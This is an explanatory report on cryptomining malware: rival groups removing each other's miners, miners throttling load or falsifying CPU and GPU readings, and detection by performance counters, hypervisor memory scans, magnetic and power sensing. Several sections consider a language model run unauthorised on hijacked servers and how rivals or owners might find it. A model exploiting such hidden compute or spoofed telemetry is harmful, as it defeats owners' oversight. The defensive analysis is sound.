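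The Ray clusters and supercomputers were powerful. Attackers in the Ray campaign sought out Nvidia's A100 graphics processors, and one hijacked cluster had a terabyte of memory. Davenport gives 192 gigabytes as an example of the memory in just one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer. That is enough to hold a 40-gigabyte model several times over, although the model would run slowly without a graphics processor.

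The owners of these powerful machines were using them. An intruder would have to share the hardware with people who may complain when their jobs slow down, whereas nobody is waiting for results on an orphaned server. Someone who wanted to run a large model for months would therefore often have to choose between a powerful machine that people are using and a weaker one that has been abandoned.

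## Rival groups that remove each other's miners

A weak password that lets one intruder into a server can let in others, so several groups may end up on the same machine, as happened with the database server that controlled the Vollgar miners. Many of the installation scripts that mining groups use look for other miners and remove them, so a rival may end an infection long before the owner notices it.

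### Why mining groups compete for a host

Miners on the same server share a processor that can do only so many calculations per second. Suppose a server earns an attacker $12 a month. If another attacker breaks in and starts an identical miner, the operating system divides the processor's time equally between the two, and each attacker earns $6. Whoever removes the other's miner gets the full $12 without having to find a new server. With *n* identical miners, each earns 1/*n* of the total, or slightly less if they also slow each other down by competing for memory.

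A rival does even more harm to an attacker who is trying to go unnoticed. Suppose the original miner runs four guessing processes on the eight cores, which keeps the load at 50%. A newcomer then starts eight more, raising the load to 100%. If all 12 processes get equal time, the original miner's share of the processor falls from a half to a third. Its operator loses a third of the income, and the higher load makes the infection much easier to notice. Kaspersky investigated an infection in Brazil by a mining group called Outlaw, and suggests that Outlaw removes other miners partly to avoid overusing the machine's processor and memory.

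*A Floating Battleground* (Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues), a study by the security company Trend Micro, adds that mining pays almost immediately. Stolen data usually takes time to turn into money, but mining can be profitable with only a few hours on a server, so groups fight for even short periods of access.

### Rocke against Pacha

The rivalry between Rocke Group and Pacha Group came to light in May 2019, when *Technical Analysis* (Sanmillan, 2019), written for the security company Intezer, examined new versions of Pacha's mining malware. The malware carried a list of files to find and remove, several with names Rocke was known to use. It also changed the host's network settings to block dozens of internet addresses, some of them linked to Rocke's mining, so that even a miner that wasn't deleted would earn nothing if it needed those addresses to reach its pool.

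Rocke's malware had its own "kill list", according to TechRadar's *Cryptomining gangs go to war over unsecured Linux systems*. Pacha's list also included security software from the cloud provider Alibaba, so on machines that relied on that software, Pacha's malware could have removed both a rival's miner and the owner's protection.

### Kinsing against TeamTNT and 8220

*TeamTNT* (2020), by the security company Cysiv, describes how TeamTNT, the cloud attacker whose wallets Sysdig later examined, attacked a group called Kinsing in a similar way. Cysiv analysed the scripts that TeamTNT ran on its victims' servers. If a script found Kinsing's program, it reported this to TeamTNT's control server, stopped the program and deleted its files. TeamTNT had copied much of this code from Kinsing. Fuentes and colleagues think TeamTNT may at first have looked for machines that Kinsing had already infected.

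Kinsing also fought a group called 8220, since both broke into servers through flaws in Oracle's WebLogic software. The two groups sometimes removed each other from the same server several times a day. Then Kinsing changed how it stored and ran its miner, so 8220's scripts could no longer find it. On one server, 8220 broke in seven times within a few days, but Kinsing removed it within 13 minutes each time.

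Some groups avoid these fights. Fuentes and colleagues found that Outlaw rarely met Kinsing or 8220 because it mostly broke in by guessing passwords, which led it to different machines. Kek Security attacked some of the same targets as Kinsing and 8220 but seldom removed rivals' miners. It seemed to have other goals and may not have cared whether it shared a host.

### Rivals on AI servers in 2026

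In March 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found an attacker's files in a folder that anyone could open. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes how the attacker used them to mine cryptocurrency on exposed servers running ComfyUI, an image-generation program. The main script, GHOST, tried to stop any program whose name matched one of more than 100 patterns. The patterns covered most well-known miners and a few names that seemed to belong to Jupyter, a notebook program often used for AI work.

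GHOST treated one rival, Hisana, differently, changing the settings of its miner so that the coins went to GHOST's wallet. A server's income could therefore pass from one criminal to another without changing the load on its processor. The attacker's logs record 97 successful break-ins during one scan of about 6,400 addresses. Censys doesn't say how many of those servers had Hisana on them, so the code is better evidence of the attacker's intentions than of how often the takeover happened.

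Groups that don't mine also remove miners. In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne were searching suspicious files for attacks on container systems when they found a script that began by deleting the tools of TeamPCP, the group behind the break-in at Trivy. They at first wondered whether another researcher had written it to clean up infections, but SentinelOne's *PCPJack* (2026) reports that the script went on to steal passwords and keys, and sent its operator a record of whether it had replaced TeamPCP on each machine. It removed TeamPCP's miners but installed none of its own, so competition for processor time can't explain the removal. The operator may have wanted to be the only thief on each server, or may have had a grudge against TeamPCP.

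### What a takeover changes for the owner

Some intruders block the way they got in so that nobody else can use it. The security company Sophos found that miners may fix a vulnerability or switch off the vulnerable service once they are inside, according to Tech Newsday's *Beware of simultaneous cyber attacks, warns Sophos* (2022). An owner who later checks whether the server needs updates might conclude that it is safe, even though a miner is still running on it. But a service that stops working, or an update that nobody remembers installing, is a clue that someone has broken in.

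Outlaw's practice seems to have changed over the years. Trend Micro's *Outlaw group distributes botnet for cryptocurrency mining, scanning and brute force* reports that an early version removed other miners but left the server open to reinfection. In the Brazilian case, Kaspersky found that Outlaw had erased the existing remote-login settings of the account it used and installed its own login key. An administrator who logged in to that account with a key would have found that the key no longer worked, which is hard to overlook on a server that someone uses.

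Criminals also sell access to servers. Fuentes and colleagues describe some who break in for this purpose and mine while they wait for a buyer, who typically wants to steal data or install ransomware. These sales may be one reason for a pattern that SecurityWeek reports, citing Sophos: when a victim is attacked several times, the first attack often comes from a miner. Finding the miner could be the owner's last chance to prevent a much more damaging attack.

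A second miner adds little to processor use, the reading that owners are most likely to check. When Fuentes and colleagues ran XMRig on one of their own cloud servers, processor use rose from an average of 13% to 100%, and a web service on the same machine became very slow or unusable. Another miner couldn't have raised the reading further, though it would have left the web service with even less processor time. Network traffic is more informative, because on servers that Kinsing and 8220 attacked, it increased with each new method the intruders set up to keep their miners running.

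Removal scripts cause the most obvious disturbance when they mistakenly stop legitimate applications. This may happen when those applications use resources the miner needs, according to Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners*, which draws on samples caught on decoy machines and elsewhere. An owner might ignore a slow database for weeks but would probably investigate one that kept shutting down. A miner that aggressively removes other programs earns more while it runs, but may therefore be found sooner.

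### How many hosts have more than one infection

None of these investigations measured how many infected hosts have several miners. Sophos' *Multiple attackers* (2022) reports an increase in organisations attacked more than once, and Wixey's *Multiple attackers increase pressure on victims, complicate incident response* (2022) mentions double and even triple infections of the same type. These cases come from organisations that asked Sophos for help, often because of ransomware. A company with only a miner is much less likely to call, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often hosts have several miners.

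Between January and August 2021, Fuentes and colleagues recorded more than 2,000 distinct signals a month from machines infected by Kinsing and 8220, but they didn't report how many machines both groups had infected.

A count of hosts with two miners would also miss most of the competition, because the losing miner may last only minutes. If 8220's seven visits took place over three days, both groups' miners were on that server for at most 91 of 4,320 minutes. A random inspection would have had at most about a 2% chance of finding both, even though the two groups were competing for the server throughout.

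Removal lists are weak evidence too, because criminals copy them. Unit 42 calls the reuse of rivals' methods a common trend among cryptojacking groups, and the title of Trend Micro's *Linux coin miner copied scripts from KORKERDS* describes an example. If TeamTNT copies a list from Kinsing, the list will name Kinsing's rivals, even if TeamTNT has never encountered them.

The attackers probably have the best data, since TeamTNT's script and the one SentinelOne found both reported back on the rivals they removed. An investigator who obtained those reports could calculate how often the groups overlapped, much as Guardicore Labs calculated dwell times from the Vollgar logs. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that rivals often infect the same exposed servers with well-known flaws, but the share of infected hosts involved is unknown.

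### Whether a miner could evict a language model

Lists of program names to remove wouldn't normally affect a language model, because they mostly contain miners and security software, but rules based on processor use could. Kaspersky found that Outlaw's script stopped any program using at least 40% of the processor unless its command contained one of a few words that marked Outlaw's own programs.

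That threshold is lower than it sounds. The command Outlaw used reports a program's processor use as a percentage of a single core, averaged over the time the program has been running. On a server with 16 cores, a program reaches 40% by using 2.5% of the total processor time. A model running on ordinary processor cores would almost certainly exceed the threshold while answering a steady stream of requests. A model on a graphics processor might too, because an ordinary core has to keep sending work to the graphics processor. The Brazilian miner didn't use graphics processors, so Outlaw's script could kill a model that was barely competing with the miner.

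GHOST's rule is narrower. A version from April 2026 stops programs that use more than 80% of the processor, but only if they run from a temporary folder or connect to ports that mining pools commonly use. It also spares common software environments, so many language models would probably keep running. However, the same version sets Nvidia graphics processors to accept only one program at a time. Censys explains that once GHOST's miner is using the graphics processor, no other program can. A model that was already running might keep its access, but it would be locked out if it restarted after the miner had taken over. The owner's image generator would be locked out too, and the owner would probably notice.

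These reports don't describe any miner that removed a hijacked language model. It could happen, judging from how the removal scripts work and from the overlap in the machines that miners and AI users want. A miner could easily remove the model before the owner noticed anything, since a script can stop a program within minutes of arriving and owners often take days or weeks. How soon a miner would arrive is unknown.

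The model's operator would also lose more time to eviction than a miner does. Suppose someone ran a 40-gigabyte model on the server that 8220 kept losing, and had to download the weights again on each of the seven visits. At one gigabit per second, the downloads would take about 37 of the 91 minutes, whereas a miner would lose almost no time to downloads. The model's operator could avoid some of this delay if the rival stopped the program but left the weights on the disk, which might happen if the rival's script didn't recognise the files.

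The owner might not learn that a model had been on the machine. The processor would stay busy after the miner took over, and a technician who eventually investigated would find the miner, which would explain the load. A technician who then deleted the miner and closed the case could miss older traces of the model, particularly if the miner's script had erased the system's logs, as TeamTNT's did.

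The risk of eviction probably depends mostly on how the operator got the machine. Someone who ran a model on an exposed server with a well-known flaw would be breaking in the same way as Kinsing, 8220 and their successors. Someone who used a stolen login to rent a new machine would have much less reason to expect rivals, just as Outlaw seldom met groups that broke in by other means. The bill for the rented machine would be a greater danger to that operator than a rival miner.

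## Running below full load and falsifying the readings

Even an operator whose miner is the only one on a host can lose that host if the owner notices the load. Some operators limit this risk by mining more slowly or only when nobody seems to be using the machine. Others run the miner at full speed and falsify the readings that would expose it.

### When a lower load pays

A miner's total yield is proportional to its load multiplied by its dwell time. A miner that runs at full load for 10 days does 10 machine-days of work. At half load, it has to last more than 20 days to do better, and if it lasts 30 days it does 15 machine-days. In general, a miner running at a fraction *f* of full load has to last more than 1/*f* times as long as one at full load to yield more.

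Whether it lasts that long depends on what ends the stay. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance of losing the host for a reason unrelated to load, such as a rival's script or a replacement server. At full load there is a further 9% chance each day that someone notices the miner and removes it. If this second risk is proportional to the load *L*, where full load is 1, then:

expected yield in machine-days = *L* / (0.01 + 0.09*L*)

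At full load the miner lasts 10 days on average and yields 10 machine-days. At half load it lasts about 18 days but yields only 9.1 machine-days, because slowing down doesn't keep rivals away. For the miner to last 30 days at half load, the risk of being noticed would have to fall by about three-quarters.

Such a large fall is plausible if the owner relies on a fixed alarm. A miner that uses 75% of the processor earns a quarter less than it would at full load, but it would never trigger an alert set at 80%. If the owner has no alarm and never looks at the load, the attacker loses that income without any benefit. An attacker who breaks into thousands of servers automatically is unlikely to know which kind of owner each one has.

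### Mining while nobody is logged in

Pausing only when someone is using the machine can reduce a miner's output less than running slowly all day. Aqua Security's *perfctl* describes malware on Linux servers that stops its "noisy" activity when a new user logs in and resumes when the server is idle. If an administrator logs in for an hour a day, the miner loses about 4% of its running time. On an office computer that someone uses for 40 hours a week, it would lose about 24%.

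While perfctl mined, it used all of the processor's capacity. It also replaced some of the server's inspection tools with altered versions that hid its activity. Aqua caught a copy on a decoy server and looked for earlier research, but at first found only complaints that victims had posted on at least a dozen websites, in languages including Spanish, Russian and Korean. The victims called the malware perfctl after its mining program. Many had evidently noticed it despite the pauses, though they couldn't find an expert's explanation.

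One weakness of this method is that people can use a server without logging in to it. An online shop's customers never log in to the machine that runs the website, but they notice when pages load slowly. An administrator who then logged in to investigate might find nothing wrong, but a graph of the past day's load could show it dropping at each login and rising afterwards, if the monitoring software still received true readings.

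How well the malware hides also depends on how much control it gains. SANS Internet Storm Center's *From Perfctl to InfoStealer* describes a lab test in which perfctl ran without administrator rights. Its hiding component didn't work, and one of the two programs it left running was openly named perfctl. Some victims may have been able to see the miner for the same reason.

Elastic Security Labs found a more selective form of pausing in the fake-installer operation that began by late 2023. The operation's miner stops whenever someone runs a program that could be used to analyse it. The operator's four known wallets had received more than 27.88 monero, worth about $13,000 at the price implied by CrowdStrike's figures for the January 2026 intrusion, but this total doesn't show how much the pauses helped to earn.

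### Operators who chose speed

In February 2026, the security company Trellix described a miner that did little to limit its load. According to Trellix's *Technical Deep Dive*, the miner spread through pirated office software, was designed for the highest possible hash rate and often destabilised its hosts. It also changed processor settings to suit Monero's hash function, a change that Trellix says can raise the hash rate by 15–50%.

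If the miner repeatedly failed to start, its controlling program could shut down the Windows desktop, making the taskbar and icons disappear, which most users would notice. Yet the same malware disguised its files as Microsoft software and restarted any of its parts that the user closed. The operator wanted the miner to keep running and was willing to annoy the user.

The malware's planned end date may help explain this. It was programmed to remove itself after 23 December 2025, and Trellix saw mining increase sharply on 8 December. A computer infected that day could mine for about 15 days at most. Running at half speed would have earned more only if the owner would otherwise have removed the miner within about a week. Trellix concluded that the campaign was not meant to run indefinitely, although The Hacker News interpreted the date as a sign that it was.

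The case is weak evidence of how victims react to an unstable computer. Trellix thought the operator was still testing the malware on a few machines, and the mining pool listed one active worker averaging about 1,240 guesses per second, a rate one home computer could reach. The code shows that the operator prioritized speed, but there were too few infections to tell whether that choice worked.

A miner found in May 2026 was slightly more restrained. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* reports that it allowed only one copy of itself to run on each server, because several copies could compete for resources, destabilise the machine and alert an administrator. That copy still adjusted itself to the processor to get the highest hash rate it could. Group-IB, the security company that investigated the miner, calls the campaign "highly covert", but the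 operator relied more on disguised program names and altered logs than on a low load.

### How common restraint is

Most miners on servers probably make little effort to limit their load. Akamai's *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* describes the typical miner of 2024 as "highly noisy" and very similar to those of ten years earlier. TechTarget reports that security professionals generally consider miners easy to detect because they slow the machines they infect. It presents perfctl as an exception.

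Published cases are an unreliable sample, though. Investigators are more likely to find a miner that slows a server than one that uses a tenth of the processor, so miners with low processor use may be more common than the reports suggest. Security companies also have a reason to write about unusual methods of hiding, which could make those methods seem more common than they are. Akamai has some evidence that depends less on load, because it can see miners' traffic to public mining pools. But it used that traffic to compare industries and didn't estimate how much of the processor each miner used.

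Where a miner runs seems to affect whether it limits its load, since most browser miners did and the miners in the 2025 AWS campaign did not. Akamai's *クリプトマイナーに関する分析*, the Japanese edition of the same article, points out that mining in the cloud keeps the noise, heat and power consumption away from the victim. The provider still has to supply the power and remove the heat.

A campaign can also last for years without much restraint. Cyber Security News describes Outlaw, the group that removed rivals' miners in Brazil, as remarkably long-lived despite its simple methods. Like the Vollgar attacker, Outlaw can make up for short infections by breaking into new servers.

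### Skidmap and SANSAR

If the owner trusts the readings, falsifying them avoids the trade-off between load and dwell time. In 2019, Trend Micro's *Skidmap Malware Uses Rootkit to Hide Mining Payload* described a miner that changed the core of a Linux server's operating system so that the processor load always appeared low. It also falsified the server's network statistics for certain addresses and hid the mining program from the list of running tasks. Mining could still have slowed the server, but an administrator who checked the load would have seen no obvious reason for it.

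SANSAR, a set of mining tools that Elastic Security Labs observed in late October 2026, does something similar for graphics processors. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that the intruder entered through an exposed Ray service, as in the earlier attacks on Ray clusters. SANSAR then managed one miner for ordinary processors and another for graphics processors. While the graphics miner ran, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reported 0% utilisation. SANSAR also replaced the real temperature and power readings with random values, between 36 and 46 °C for temperature and between 100 and 200 watts for power.

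It is unclear what first drew Elastic's attention to the intrusion, but the intruder had to take several steps before falsifying the readings, including sending jobs to Ray, listing the machine's graphics processors and sending that list to an outside server. Falsifying the readings later wouldn't remove these steps from any logs already stored on another computer. After the May 2026 case, Group-IB advised sending logs immediately to an outside system where an intruder can't alter them.

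### Whether SANSAR's readings agree with each other

Each of SANSAR's false readings might look normal alone, but together they are suspicious, because a graphics processor that reports 0% utilisation should draw far less power than a busy one. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reported an estimate for the cryptocurrency Pearl that works out at 350 watts per card. That is the rated maximum of an RTX 3090, so the estimate is probably based on the rating rather than on measurements. SANSAR's supposedly idle cards would be drawing 29–57% of those 350 watts.

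This comparison wouldn't expose SANSAR on every machine. Large server cards use more power when idle than cards in home computers, especially when a program's data is in their memory, so a reading near 100 watts might be normal for some of them. A steady 200 watts at 0% utilisation would be much harder to explain.

The random changes are probably a better clue. If SANSAR picks each temperature and power reading independently, with every value in the range equally likely, consecutive readings would differ by an average of 3.3 °C and 33 watts. A real card's power can change that quickly, but its temperature changes more slowly because the metal around the chip takes time to warm and cool. Over a day, a real card also tends to be hotter when it has been using more power, but the false readings would show no such relationship.

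Some combinations of temperature and power would also imply implausible changes in cooling. If the air entering the server is at 25 °C, a card at 46 °C and 100 watts is 0.21 °C above the air for each watt it uses. A card at 36 °C and 200 watts is only 0.055 °C above it per watt. A faster fan could explain some of the difference, but the cooling couldn't become almost four times as effective from one reading to the next and then worsen again.

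An owner who is using the machine could notice the false readings without any calculation. An engineer who starts training a model expects utilisation to rise, and would have good reason to investigate if it stayed at 0%. On an unused machine, 0% would look normal. The inconsistencies between the readings are fairly easy to fix. A later version of SANSAR could report lower power and smoother temperatures, so a detection rule based on its current readings might not work for long.

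### What false readings can't change

A dashboard on another computer may not protect against false readings, because the readings often come from the monitored server itself. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that runs on a server and makes its graphics processors' temperature, utilisation, memory use and power readings available to such dashboards. An intruder who controls the server could alter the readings before they leave it. It is unclear whether SANSAR's changes affect this program.

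An intruder might also stop the readings altogether. Researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose DCGM Exporter anyone on the internet could reach, and hundreds of these exporters had a flaw that let outsiders crash them. A gap in the readings could alert the operator only if someone had set an alert for missing data. The exposed exporters also revealed which graphics processors each server had and how busy they were, which would help an attacker choose a machine.

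Measurements taken outside the host don't depend on what its software reports. Suppose a server has eight cards, each using 350 watts to mine while SANSAR reports an average of 150 watts per card. The reported total is 1,200 watts, but the cards draw 2,800. A power meter on the rack would include the unreported 1,600 watts, and the cooling system would have to remove the resulting heat. A customer who rents the server usually can't read that meter. The provider can, but it may not know what the customer's software is reporting, so neither might be able to compare the two figures.

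A cloud provider can also measure a virtual machine's CPU use from outside the machine, where a miner like Skidmap couldn't fake a low reading. Graphics processor use may be harder to monitor because some cloud services rely on software inside the customer's machine to measure it.

Network equipment also keeps its own records, which don't depend on the statistics the host displays. perfctl reached its mining pools through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic is going, but its connections to Tor remained visible, and Aqua recommends looking for them. A miner running at half speed still has to contact its pool.

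In the PoeLLM case, Lumen could act on network evidence without access to any infected server. Tom's Hardware reports that Lumen blocked all traffic to and from the malware's control servers. But Lumen could do this only on its own network, and three of the 12 control servers were still active when it published its findings.

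## Detecting mining from hardware and power measurements

A miner that falsifies a server's load reading still has to do its calculations, which change the processor's event counts and the server's power draw and magnetic field. Measurements taken on the server give the most detail about each program, while those taken outside it often don't show which program is responsible.

### Counting events inside the processor

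Utilisation is the easiest reading to collect, but it doesn't distinguish a miner from a video encoder that keeps the processor just as busy. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, call load monitoring ineffective on its own because it raises false alarms and misses miners. They instead used hardware performance counters, which are circuits in the processor that count events such as completed instructions and cache misses. A cache miss happens when the processor needs data that isn't in its small, fast cache and has to fetch it from slower memory.

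Mining leaves a steady pattern in these counts because a miner repeats the same calculation for every guess. Suppose each guess takes a million instructions and causes 2,000 cache misses, and the processor makes 500 guesses per second. In every tenth of a second, the counters record about 50 million instructions and 100,000 cache misses. If the miner pauses half the time, both counts fall by half, but the ratio stays at 500 instructions per miss. The counts vary much more for most programs that people use directly, because the work changes with what the person is doing.

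Gangwal and colleagues tested this on two laptops with different Intel processors. For each sample, they recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second for 30 seconds. A few kinds came from the operating system and the rest from the processor. On each laptop, they took 50 samples from each of 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 ordinary tasks, including video calls, a game and video encoding. They trained a program to tell mining from other work on 90% of the samples, tested it on the rest, and did this ten times with different splits. The better of their two methods made no mistakes on one laptop and was 99.9% accurate on the other. Samples of only five seconds worked nearly as well.

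The program also detected Bitcoin miners that weren't in its training data, because every Bitcoin miner has to run the same hash function. However, a pattern learned on one model of processor didn't work on another, so a company with 20 models would need 20 sets of training samples.

The tests were also easier than real detection in several ways. The researchers restarted the laptop before each sample, recorded one program at a time and let the miners use the whole processor. They acknowledge that a miner could escape detection by limiting or altering its work, at some cost in income, but they didn't test this. Their Monero miner used CryptoNight, which RandomX has since replaced. RandomX runs random programs, which may make the counts vary more from one guess to the next. The differences would probably even out over thousands of guesses, but this study doesn't show whether they do.

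MineGuard, a system from 2017, had already applied the same idea to cloud servers, detecting miners on both ordinary and graphics processors. Its designers reported a detection rate of about 99.7% and a slowdown of less than 0.01%. They also adjusted the system for the noise that virtual machines add to the counts. Gangwal and Conti (2019) say in *Cryptomining cannot Change its Spots* that MineGuard relies on privileged access to the counters. Cloud customers usually don't have that access from inside a rented machine, so the provider would normally have to run such a system for them.

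### Intel's detector in Microsoft Defender

Counter-based detection reached ordinary office computers in April 2021, when Microsoft added Intel's Threat Detection Technology to Defender for Endpoint, its security software for companies. Intel's software reads the processor's counters and uses machine learning to look for patterns typical of mining. Defender combines the result with other evidence before it blocks a program. Some of the machine learning runs on the graphics processor built into many Intel chips, so that constant monitoring doesn't slow the computer much.

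Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) describes how the software caught a miner called Mehcrypt. The miner ran its code inside Notepad, the Windows text editor, so a user checking the list of running programs would have seen a familiar name. Processor use jumped to its maximum and stayed there. Intel's software detected the pattern in the counts, and Defender stopped the process based on that detection and evidence that something had inserted code into Windows programs.

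The case doesn't show how much the counters contributed, since a text editor that uses the whole processor is suspicious anyway. Microsoft gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the feature. It reports that in late July 2022, Defender's various methods were detecting miners that misuse legitimate Windows programs on more than 200,000 devices a day. Yet it counted only hundreds of thousands of devices a month with miners of any kind. Both figures can be right only if many of the same devices appeared day after day, which suggests that blocking a miner often didn't remove it.

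As of August 2022, the feature worked on Intel Core processors from the sixth generation onwards, which covered most Intel office computers but not machines with other makers' processors. It also runs on the computer it protects, and an intruder who gains full control of a computer can disable every detection tool on it, as Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *MagTracer* (2023).

### Scanning a rented machine from underneath

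Cloud providers can look for miners from the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into virtual machines for several customers. The hypervisor manages each virtual machine's memory, so it can read that memory without running anything inside the machine. An intruder who has taken over a virtual machine normally still has no access to the hypervisor.

Google Cloud's *VM Threat Detection overview* describes a service that scans each virtual machine's memory as soon as the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes afterwards. The service checks the memory for code fingerprints of known miners and for constants used in mining calculations. It also uses the names of running programs, their processor use and the hardware performance counters.

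The same service looks for rootkits, malware that alters the core of the operating system to hide itself, as Skidmap did. One of its checks compares the operating system's queue of programs waiting for processor time with its separate list of running programs. A rootkit can remove a miner from the list, but the miner has to be in the queue to run. A program that appears only in the queue is therefore a sign of tampering. Google doesn't report how many rootkits it has found with this check.

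Google first offered the service as a preview that customers had to switch on. Peacock, in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, justified it partly by citing a Google report that attackers had used 86% of compromised cloud machines for mining. The scans are now on by default, but only for organisations with the Premium level of Google's security service. VM Threat Detection reports a running miner again every 24 hours. It would have produced about 46 reports on the accounting server that mined for 46 days in the earlier example, but someone would still have had to read one to discover the miner.

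The service covers few Windows miners and doesn't support machines with Arm processors. It also can't scan Google's Confidential VMs, which encrypt their memory to keep it private even from Google, so companies that use them give up a defence against miners. Because the mining checks look for known mining code, they probably wouldn't flag a language model.

### Measuring magnetic fields

An electric current produces a magnetic field, and a busy processor draws more current than an idle one. Gangwal and Conti used this to look for mining on a computer they couldn't log in to. They had in mind an employer who suspects an employee of mining on a personal laptop at work, or an employee who suspects that a company laptop is infected.

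Gangwal and Conti placed a smartphone beside each of two laptops and recorded the magnetic field with the phone's built-in sensor. The laptops mined 12 cryptocurrencies and did 12 other tasks, from web browsing to training a machine-learning model. The method was right about 86% of the time on both laptops. The published results imply that it mistook 10–14% of the ordinary tasks for mining, too many for routine monitoring. The phone also had to be near the processor, and as with the counters, a pattern learned on one processor didn't reliably work on another. They left tests in server rooms, where other machines also produce magnetic fields, for later work.

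Xiao and colleagues built a better sensor for graphics processors. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, mining produced a strong signal that repeated about 1,500 times a second. The card makes guesses in large batches, and its current rises and falls as one batch ends and the next begins. At the card's rate of 32 million guesses per second, 1,500 cycles would mean about 21,000 guesses per batch. Ethereum's hash function combines calculation with a lot of reading from memory, and the signal disappeared when the researchers removed either part. Training an AI model, drawing 3D graphics and decoding video didn't produce the signal.

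The speed of the cycle depends on the card, so the system first uses the card's specifications to estimate which speeds to look for. Across 14 card models, it detected 98.6% of mining samples on average, and fewer than 0.7% of other samples caused false alarms on any model. In a small room with more than 30 servers, it still detected 97.4% and raised no false alarms. The magnetic sensor costs about $3, and the whole prototype about $40.

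When Xiao and colleagues trained the detector on one graphics card and tested it on the other 13, the average detection rate fell to 83.3%, and on one card model it was only 49%. The rate also fell below 50% when a demanding game or graphics program took most of the card's time from the miner. All 14 cards were consumer models, so the results may not apply to the server cards that companies buy for AI. The sensor has to be within about 24 centimetres of a metal case, so a data centre would need at least one for every few machines. The researchers suggest that a single sensor could cover a server with several graphics cards, but they tested only computers with one card.

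### Electricity and heat

The team originally planned to measure electricity directly, and the power lines inside the computer gave a clearer signal than the magnetic field. But using those lines would have meant cutting wires, "and nobody wanted to go that far", Xiao told Communications of the ACM. Graphics cards have built-in power sensors, but these typically take only about 100 readings a second, and detecting a cycle that repeats 1,500 times a second requires at least 3,000. Their readings also pass through the host, where an intruder can change them, as SANSAR did.

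A power meter on a rack is slower still, but it can measure the servers' total electricity use, which is often enough to expose extra equipment. Some people hide their own mining computers in a crawlspace or storage room to use someone else's electricity. Such operations are regularly discovered and the equipment confiscated, according to Hindustan Times, which doesn't explain how they are found. Electricity and heat are likely clues, because a hidden machine adds all of its consumption to the building's total.

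A hijacked server is much harder to spot on a building's electricity meter than hidden mining machines are. Suppose an office building uses 50 kilowatts at night. Ten hidden mining machines that draw 1.2 kilowatts each would raise this by 24%. If an intruder instead runs a miner on one of the company's own servers, and the server's power rises from 200 to 500 watts, the building's total rises by only 0.6%. A meter on that server alone would show a rise of 150%.

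Heat provides much the same evidence as power draw, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A temperature sensor behind the server would detect the extra heat from mining, but a blocked air filter or a hot afternoon could also raise the reading. Neither power nor temperature measurements can identify the program that is running. They are most useful for checking the host's own readings, because a server that reports being idle while drawing 500 watts needs an explanation.

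### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector with excellent test results can be wrong about most of the machines it flags, because miners are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, 10 of them infected, and its detector catches 99% of miners and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean servers. It would flag about 10 infected servers and about 100 clean ones.

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

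share of alerts that are right = 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

So about 10 of the company's 110 alerts are correct. If each takes 15 minutes to investigate, the company spends about 27 hours finding 10 miners. That might be worthwhile once, but the staff will soon stop taking the alerts seriously if 100 new false ones arrive every day.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching more miners. Even if the detector caught every miner, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms from 1% of clean servers to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%.

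The magnetic detector's average false-alarm rate was 0.31%, so about a quarter of its alerts on these servers would be correct. The smartphone method would produce roughly 1,000 or more false alerts and eight or nine correct ones. The smartphone method makes more sense for checking a laptop already under suspicion. If half the suspected laptops were mining, well over 80% of its alerts would be correct.

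The magnetic detector needs only one second of data to reach a decision, so it could check a machine 86,400 times a day. At its average false alarm rate, a clean machine that was busy all day could cause about 268 false alarms. The owner can avoid most of these by responding only after the detector has flagged the machine for several minutes, since a miner usually runs much longer than that. Waiting helps less if the same harmless program triggers the detector every time it runs.

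Combining two kinds of evidence is often better. If a second test also raises false alarms on 1% of clean servers, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only about one clean server in 10,000 will fail both. In the example, the company would have about 10 correct alerts and one false one. Defender uses this approach, combining the processor's counts with evidence of inserted code. In practice the mistakes may be partly related, because unusual software can look suspicious in several ways.

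### From the laboratory to the data centre

Laboratory tests rarely reveal this problem because they usually contain far more mining than a real network does. Half of the samples in each of Gangwal's two studies came from miners, compared with one server in 1,000 at the example company. When Sysdig built a detector with machine learning, it also had very few examples of mining compared with other activity, and it identified a large number of false alarms as one of the main risks.

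The tests also include few ordinary programs. Gangwal and colleagues tested their counter-based detector on unfamiliar miners but not on unfamiliar harmless programs, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. A company might run thousands of programs, and some, such as encryption or file-checking tools, repeat one calculation many times, as miners do.

A detector that makes no mistakes in testing could still raise many false alarms in use. The counter study tested 55 ordinary samples in each of its ten rounds, or 550 in total. By the statistical rule of three, a detector that makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3/*n*. For 550 tests that is about 0.5%, or about 50 false alarms among 10,000 servers. The uncertainty is larger than this because some samples appeared in more than one round and all of them came from the same 11 tasks.

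Despite these limits, counters are still more informative than utilisation in a data centre where machines are supposed to be busy. Steady high load is normal on a server that trains AI models for weeks at a time, as it is on Bath's supercomputer, so an alarm set at 80% utilisation would sound almost constantly.

A miner on such a server may not raise the power reading either. If the graphics processors are already fully loaded, the miner has to take time from the owner's job. If it takes 10% of the machine's time, a 20-day training run will take about 22 days, with little change in power draw or heat. An engineer who knows how quickly the job should progress could notice the delay, but might blame slow storage or a software update.

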